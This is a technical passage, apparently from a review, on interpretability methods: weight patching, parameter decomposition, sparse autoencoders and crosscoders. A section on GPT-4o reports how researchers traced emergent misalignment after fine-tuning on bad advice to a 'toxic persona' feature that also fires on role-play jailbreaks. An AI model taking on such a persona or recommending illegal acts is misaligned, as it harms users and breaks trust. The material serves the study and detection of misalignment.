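With $F$ as the similarity between a model's activation and $v$, the score has the same form as the recovery score in activation patching:

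$$E_w = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}},$$

averaged over prompts.

The researchers also ran activation patching with the same prompts and score, copying the component's activation from the tuned model and leaving the weights unchanged. The copied activation depends on all the tuned model's earlier layers, whereas a component with swapped weights still receives its input from the base model. A head that only relays the instruction signal should therefore score well when its activation is copied but badly when its weights are swapped, because the base model gives it no signal to relay. A neuron whose new weights create the signal can score well in both tests.

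On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Ablating the early neurons caused more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the capability and that the heads collect and route the signal. They assessed neurons after the anchor layer by the model's output instead of $v$, and these neurons seem to turn the signal into text.

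To connect the two groups, the researchers looked for neurons that supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these overlapped with the neurons from weight patching by 35 per cent on average, and by 54 per cent for the best-matching head. Both searches rank neurons partly by how fine-tuning changed their weights, which weakens the overlap as evidence of a connection. In a more direct test, the researchers put the tuned weights of the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons into the base model. This recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions, and the components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching.

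Swapping every neuron separately is slow. On three RTX 4090 graphics cards it took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. As with attribution patching, a gradient can replace the separate runs:

$$F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_{p} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where the sum covers the component's weights and $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that fine-tuning made to weight $p$. This took 6 seconds for the smallest model and 28 for the largest. The top 1,000 neurons matched those from exact swaps 80 per cent of the time in the smallest model, but only 49 per cent in the largest, so the shortcut is least reliable where it saves the most time.

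Weight patching can miss important weights for other reasons. Ablating a fairly small group of early neurons made performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. A neuron that works only together with others may get a low score when researchers swap it alone. The method also cannot detect weights that are the same in both models. If fine-tuning merely triggers a mechanism that the base model already has, as several studies of weight differences suggest, weight patching can find the trigger but not the mechanism.

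Only six tasks in the benchmark gave anchor vectors strong enough to use, so the results also provide little evidence about instructions without a clear direction of this kind.

### Splitting the weights into components

Weight patching also takes for granted that heads and neurons are the right units to swap. Sharkey and colleagues list how to divide a network into interpretable parts among the open questions of the field. Parameter decomposition tries to learn the parts from the model itself. It writes the model's weights $\theta$ as a sum

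$$\theta = \sum_{c} P_c,$$

in which each component $P_c$ has an entry for every weight, so it can extend over many neurons or several layers. Imagine that a model stores "the sky is blue" in neurons scattered across its layers. One component should then contain this knowledge, and removing it should affect only prompts on which the model uses the fact.

Many sets of components add up to $\theta$, and most are useless, so *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) adds two requirements. The model should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank.

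#### A toy model with known components

The network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that squeezes five features into two dimensions is a convenient test. Each column of its weight matrix is the direction for one feature, and the five directions can form a regular pentagon:

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The natural components are five matrices $Z^{(1)}$ to $Z^{(5)}$, each of which keeps one column of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and each has rank one. If only feature 1 is active, the network computes

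$$W^T W \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.31 \\ -0.81 \\ -0.81 \\ 0.31 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU turns this into $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. (A trained network can use longer columns to bring the first number closer to 1.) With $Z^{(1)}$ in place of $W$, the result before the bias is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and the final output is the same, so the other four components are unnecessary on this input.

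Singular value decomposition cannot find these components. A matrix with two rows has rank at most two, so the decomposition gives no more than two pieces.

#### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues train the components by gradient descent. On each batch of inputs, they use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keep a fixed number with the largest estimates, and run the network with only those. Training then reduces three losses:

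- the squared difference between $\theta$ and the sum of all the components
- the difference between the original output and the output with only the selected components
- the sum of $\lambda^p$ over the singular values $\lambda$ of the selected components' matrices, with $p$ between 0 and 1, which pushes the matrices towards low rank

In the toy model, the learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too short. The method was also fragile and often needed extensive tuning. Researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, and they wouldn't normally know that number for a real model. Memory use is an even bigger problem, because every component is as large as the whole network.

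#### Stochastic decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address the memory cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T.$$

Each subcomponent takes only two vectors to store, like a rank-one adapter. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which the pentagon example requires. If a mechanism needs a higher rank or several layers, researchers have to assemble it afterwards from subcomponents that tend to be active together.

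They also replace the gradient estimates. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which represents how necessary the subcomponent is on input $x$. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \bigl(1 - g_c(x)\bigr)\, r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact. One with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present, and one with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40 per cent of its strength. The masked model must still reproduce the original output, while a separate penalty pushes every $g_c(x)$ towards zero.

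Random masks are a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing. Masks that weaken only one of them would show that each has an effect.

On the toy model with five features, and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions, the newer method matched the true columns more closely. The scores are averages over columns, and 1 is perfect on both measures:

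| Toy model | Measure | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Relative length | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Relative length | 0.935 | 1.010 |

The correct answer is less obvious in another toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. The attribution-based method split the output weights in roughly the same way, but the stochastic one found 50 subcomponents there that were active together and seemed to form a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older method's result came from a bad choice for the number of active components. But they say they didn't know beforehand which answer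 to expect, and their own method also split the output weights into about 100 parts when they set the penalty on importance too high.

### How far decomposition had scaled by late 2026

The largest published decomposition described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, was of a language model with about 67 million parameters. According to the review, that model is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models, for which researchers have released large sets of feature dictionaries.

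In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed that four-layer model. They left out the embeddings, so the method covered about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, just under 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were active at each token. They added adversarial masks to the random ones, searching the permitted range for the masks that damaged the output most.

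Most of the subcomponents examined in the query and key matrices of one attention layer were spread over several heads. Ablating a single query subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Patching weights one head at a time would have divided this mechanism into several apparently separate parts.

The decomposition is a rough copy of the model. Its prediction loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents present, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The loss rose to 2.94 with only the subcomponents that had an importance above zero, and the original had reached that level after about 12 per cent of its training. The subcomponents marked as unimportant also matter more than they should. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25 after 160 steps, while deleting every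 weight matrix gives about 67. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition fails at 160 steps.

Decomposing only the part of the model that processes chosen inputs takes less compute than decomposing the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey do this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, adding one large component to handle everything else. They tested the method on toy models and small language models, and in one case extracted a submodel for CSS, the language used to style web pages.

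### Cost, inputs and uniqueness

Weight patching is more practical when an investigator has both models and a way to measure the behaviour. It requires no training, and the gradient version takes seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters. Parameter decomposition needs only one model and a broad sample of inputs, so researchers can use it even when they don't have a base model or don't know what behaviour to look for. However, they have to train thousands of components and then interpret them. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the compute needed for large models as vast.

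Exact weight patching always gives the same scores for a fixed pair of models, set of prompts and vector $v$, but that doesn't make the explanation unique. Different groups of weights might each be enough to restore a behaviour, just as ROME could change the same fact at many layers.

Even a correct decomposition can be ambiguous. In another toy model, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. Their method correctly found two subcomponents for it, but many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity, so only their sum has a definite meaning. In the language model, the number of subcomponents in use stayed at around 6,500 to 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. This suggests that the method doesn't keep splitting the weights more finely as more subcomponents become available, although a stable count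 doesn't prove that each run found the same ones.

The number of subcomponents a prediction seems to need also depends on how strictly researchers test the ones left out. Given "The princess lost", the small language model assigns "her" a probability of 59 per cent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" when the researchers switched off the rest. When the prediction also had to hold under random and adversarial masks, they needed 150. Even with those 150 intact, the worst masks they found for the other subcomponents lowered the probability of "her" to 44 per cent.

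## Feature dictionaries: training one and searching it for a behaviour

Researchers have split activations into features in much larger models than any whose weights they have decomposed. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activations saved from the model. The SAE learns a feature dictionary, which an investigator can search for features that are active when the model misbehaves.

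### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes an activation $x$, such as the residual stream at a middle layer, and computes one number for each feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its $f_i$, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss with two terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet:

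$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so that only a few features explain each activation. It includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making its activations small and its directions long.

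Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. The activation $(3, 4)$ is 5 times the third direction, but it is also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty is $5\lambda$ for the single feature and $7\lambda$ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

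The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. With only the third feature active, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 1$, the SAE reconstructs $(3, 4)$ as $(2.7, 3.6)$.

Instead of using such a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In the example, an encoder that measures the activation along each direction gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. Using all three would give $(6, 8)$, but with $k = 1$ only the 5 remains and the reconstruction is exact. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other activation functions at the same sparsity. For a given reconstruction error, inserting the TopK reconstruction into the model worsened its predictions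 the least.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which leaves about 12 million in use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an extra loss, AuxK, that removes almost all dead features.

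### Searching GPT-4o for the source of misalignment

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to study why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. They had trained the SAE on the model's pretraining data, on the assumption that the important concepts form during pretraining. Their search went as follows:

1. Run the model from before the fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, calculate how much its average activation rose.
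2. Rank the features by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 features and have another model grade the answers for misalignment. Keep the features with the strongest effect, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers are incoherent.
4. Interpret the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them most, and the tokens that their directions promote under the logit lens.

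Steering towards the ten remaining features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked 10th by rise in activation. Only three of the others were in the top 100, and the lowest ranked 573rd. The features whose activations rise most are therefore often not the ones that affect misalignment most, and a shortlist of the top 100 would have missed six of the ten.

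Some promoted tokens were more helpful than others. Those for the toxic persona feature included "killing" and "assault", but also "allot". Those for feature 89 included "align", "preferably" and "mission", which suggest no clear theme. The top examples for feature 89, long passages of sarcastic bad advice, were much clearer. The top examples for the toxic persona feature were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. That feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a character.

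The ten features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. An investigator who measures only an overall misalignment score would miss these differences.

The researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. They also tried the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them without knowing about the misalignment. However, it is unclear how that person would choose a causal test.

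Features that become less active are also worth checking. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same method to find the features whose activity fell most. Several of these represent helpful assistant personas and are causally linked to aligned behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for several models, in which only 7 to 27 per cent of features changed after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers. In early layers the changes were mostly in features for the structure of the prompt, so the choice of layer affects what a search can find.

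### Ranking by attribution

A feature can become much more active without affecting the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks features by their estimated effect on the behaviour rather than by their increase in activity. The method needs only one model and pairs of that model's completions for the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without.

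Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on the bad completion. The attribution of a feature with direction $d_i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

The attribution $\delta$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ returned to its average. Suppose the activation is 3 above average along $d_i$ and the gradient there is −0.2. Then $\delta = 0.6$, so the feature made the bad completion considerably more likely. If the gradient is zero, the attribution is zero however active the feature is. The researchers average $\delta$ over the prompt and subtract its value for the good completion. The activations on the prompt are the same for both completions, so a feature scores highly only if it favours one over the other.

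They used 35 pairs of completions to test the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs to test it on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. In both cases they compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by difference in activation between two models. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

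The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either behaviour. A feature this general is a useful lead, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes the two behaviours. Attribution also relies on a linear approximation, so, like attribution patching, it can fail when the gradient changes sharply.

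### Automated labels and their scores

Nobody can read the top examples of millions of features, so researchers have a language model write the labels. It receives excerpts with the activating tokens marked and describes what they have in common. A second model tests the label on other excerpts. In detection scoring, it guesses which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted, and in simulation it predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token.

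Feature labels are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably describe the feature as firing on "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score. When the researchers turned some of their labels into text-search patterns, about half matched the feature almost perfectly and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that the scores depend mostly on recall, the share of a feature's activations that the label covers, so a vague label can score well.

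Researchers can test a feature's label by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a baseline method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

The scores also depend heavily on arbitrary choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. Average scores hardly changed between draws, but the top ten features often did. With simulation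 and detection, the top tens from two draws overlapped by close to the amount expected by chance. Some differences between corpora may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but this can't explain differences between draws from the same corpus. An investigator should therefore not drop a candidate feature because of one low score.

Researchers can also measure interpretability without labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. Over 56 features, people chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the features similar scores (rank correlation 0.85). This suggests that people can recognise many features even when a one-sentence label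 fails. But the test takes its examples of a feature from excerpts that activate it, so it can't reveal cases the feature missed.

### Features that miss cases

A feature may fire only on harmful requests and still miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, without using a label for the feature, and measured how often the feature fired on the new texts.

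In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, the researchers looked at 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The 82 make up only about 6 per cent, but the researchers had excluded rare features, for which they couldn't collect enough examples. The new texts did not cause the failures, since people rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for actual examples.

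Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Among dictionaries of the same size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found nearly the opposite for rare features in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. When they raised $k$, the number of features active at once, from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. The two studies may not conflict, since Tian and colleagues averaged over common features in much larger dictionaries with a different activation function.

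Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the top-$k$ cut-off. Rare features often score just above it, so a slight change in wording can let other features displace them. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps rare features ranked above their competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

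### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, so "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for words beginning with a lowercase L and another for words beginning with an uppercase L. Both are easy to recognise, so splitting is not necessarily a problem. But it can push the features behind a behaviour down the ranking, because each is active on only some of the prompts.

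Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that appeared to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and it fired strongly enough to contribute about as much of that information as the general feature usually did. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but ablation had little effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature.

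The cause is the same preference for few features that decided the reading of $(3, 4)$. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length 1. Representing $p + c$ with two features incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing along $p + c$ needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$, and the reconstruction is just as good. Because "short" always starts with S, one feature can represent both, but this leaves an unexplained gap in the general "starts with S" feature, which no longer activates on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it.

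The specific concepts can also be the ones that disappear. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a parent concept such as fruit with $k$ of its children active, such as apple and pear. The penalty is a fixed $\lambda$ for each active feature. Representing each child costs $k\lambda$. Using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each child. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

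$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two active children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the gaps between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, including in word families held back for testing.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the idea that a feature which absorbs part of a more general one fires only on examples of the general concept. One feature that absorbed "starts with S" fired on 4,379 tokens, but only 56 per cent of them began with S. Each absorbing feature also accounted for only about 1 per cent of the tokens that the general feature missed. If a "deception" feature were absorbed in the same way, an investigator would have to find many partly related features to recover the missing cases.

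### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for a smaller one on Pythia-160M. Even when the smaller one was trained nine times, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one run. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their features than TopK SAEs did, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction than smaller ones.

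Some unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label had a high detection score. A single dictionary can therefore lack a feature that another run would have found.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser test that compares only decoder directions, a feature had, on average, a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable ones carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and predicting the next token, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

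The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions but lay in much the same subspace. The SAEs had divided that subspace up differently, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If a candidate feature is unstable, it may be better to test the subspace than the single direction. Unstable features had a small effect on average, but some could still matter for a rare behaviour, because an effect on a rare behaviour would hardly change the average.

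#### Attempts to make them stable

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates and initialised a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE and was more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between runs for ReLU and TopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still use different features to explain the same activation, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the stability of both the directions and the explanations. For the explanations, they matched the features of two runs, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. They changed a TopK SAE in three stages. They first allowed negative activations, then penalised overlap between directions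 likely to be active together, and then replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

| SAE | Same active features, synthetic data | Same active features, Pythia-160M | Similarity of directions, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Also less overlap | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Also five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

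The full method was almost perfect on synthetic data built from known features, but on a real language model it was slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE. Allowing negative activations helped most on the real model. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) had more success with a better encoder, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, it improved the consistency of directions by 17.6 per cent and of feature activations by 35.9 per cent over the average of six kinds of SAE.

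Some reported gains have not held up. Archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to combinations of real data points, had seemed very stable across training runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs compared all started from the same decoder. Because they already agreed before training, their agreement afterwards could not show that the restriction had any effect. The safest check at present is to train more than one dictionary from different starting weights and see whether the candidate features reappear.

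### What the dictionary leaves out

A search can rank only the features in the dictionary. If a dictionary contained just the direction $(1, 0)$, it would rebuild $(3, 4)$ as $(3, 0)$, leaving an error of $(0, 4)$. The dictionary would have no feature for a behaviour that depends on the second number. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error could be as much as 35 per cent of the variance.

Researchers call this remainder dark matter. Part of it comes from features the SAE could have learned but didn't. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The errors of the general-purpose SAEs were easier to predict with a linear function of the activations, which suggests that they still contained linear features the SAEs had missed. The specialised SAEs captured more of these and left a smaller error. Someone investigating medical advice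 might therefore do better with a dictionary trained on medical text. It is less clear how much error even the largest dictionary would leave. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers have fitted the error with a curve that levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, but this doesn't prove that every method would leave such an error.

Researchers can test whether the error matters for a behaviour by replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ while the model runs. If the behaviour disappears, the error probably contains something the behaviour needs, or the replacement has damaged the model more generally. Many researchers, including Chanin and colleagues, avoid that damage by adding the error back after they edit a feature. This keeps the model's behaviour intact, but it also preserves anything hidden in the error.

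A dictionary trained on the base model may have no entry for a direction that the model starts to use during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary from both the base and fine-tuned models.

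## Crosscoders: one feature dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns one feature dictionary from the base and fine-tuned models at once, which avoids having to match two separate dictionaries. Training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the fine-tuned model would capture features that the base model's SAE lacks, but its dictionary would be hard to match to the first, since even SAEs trained on the same model differ considerably.

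### Shared activations, separate vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method for comparing layers as well as models. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run both on the same text and save their activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at one layer. The encoder reads both and computes a single activation for each feature $j$:

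$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + w_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right).$$

The decoder has two vectors for each feature, one for each model, and uses them to rebuild the two activations separately:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

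The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors to an L1 penalty on the lengths of both vectors:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

If a feature is useful for rebuilding only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink towards zero. The relative norm measures this:

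$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

A feature with norms of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.95) = 0.975$. Researchers usually call a feature chat-only if it scores above 0.9, base-only if it scores below 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a similar measure on pretraining checkpoints to identify features specific to one stage.

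Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

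### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) finds that many chat-only features are artefacts of the loss and describes two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty sets the base vector to zero for a concept that the base model represents only weakly. Suppose a concept, whenever present, has size 5 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the concept is smaller than that. With $\lambda = 1$, the chat contribution is 4.5 and the base contribution is 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept exists in both models. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

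In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept in the base model through other features. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared feature adds $\lambda f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same text add the same amount, $\lambda f\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lambda f\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

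BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of the vectors, so a weak base vector can remain nonzero. It also limits how many features can be active, so splitting a concept into two features leaves fewer for other concepts.

### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only feature is real, Minder and colleagues check how much of it is present in the base model's activations. They take the feature's contribution to the chat model and look for the multiple of it that best fits the base activations over many tokens $x$:

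$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide, giving $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. For example, suppose a feature contributes $(4, 0)$ on a token where the chat activation is $(4, 3)$ and the base activation is $(1, 3)$. The best multiples are 1 for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.25. The feature is much weaker in the base model but not absent, regardless of its relative norm.

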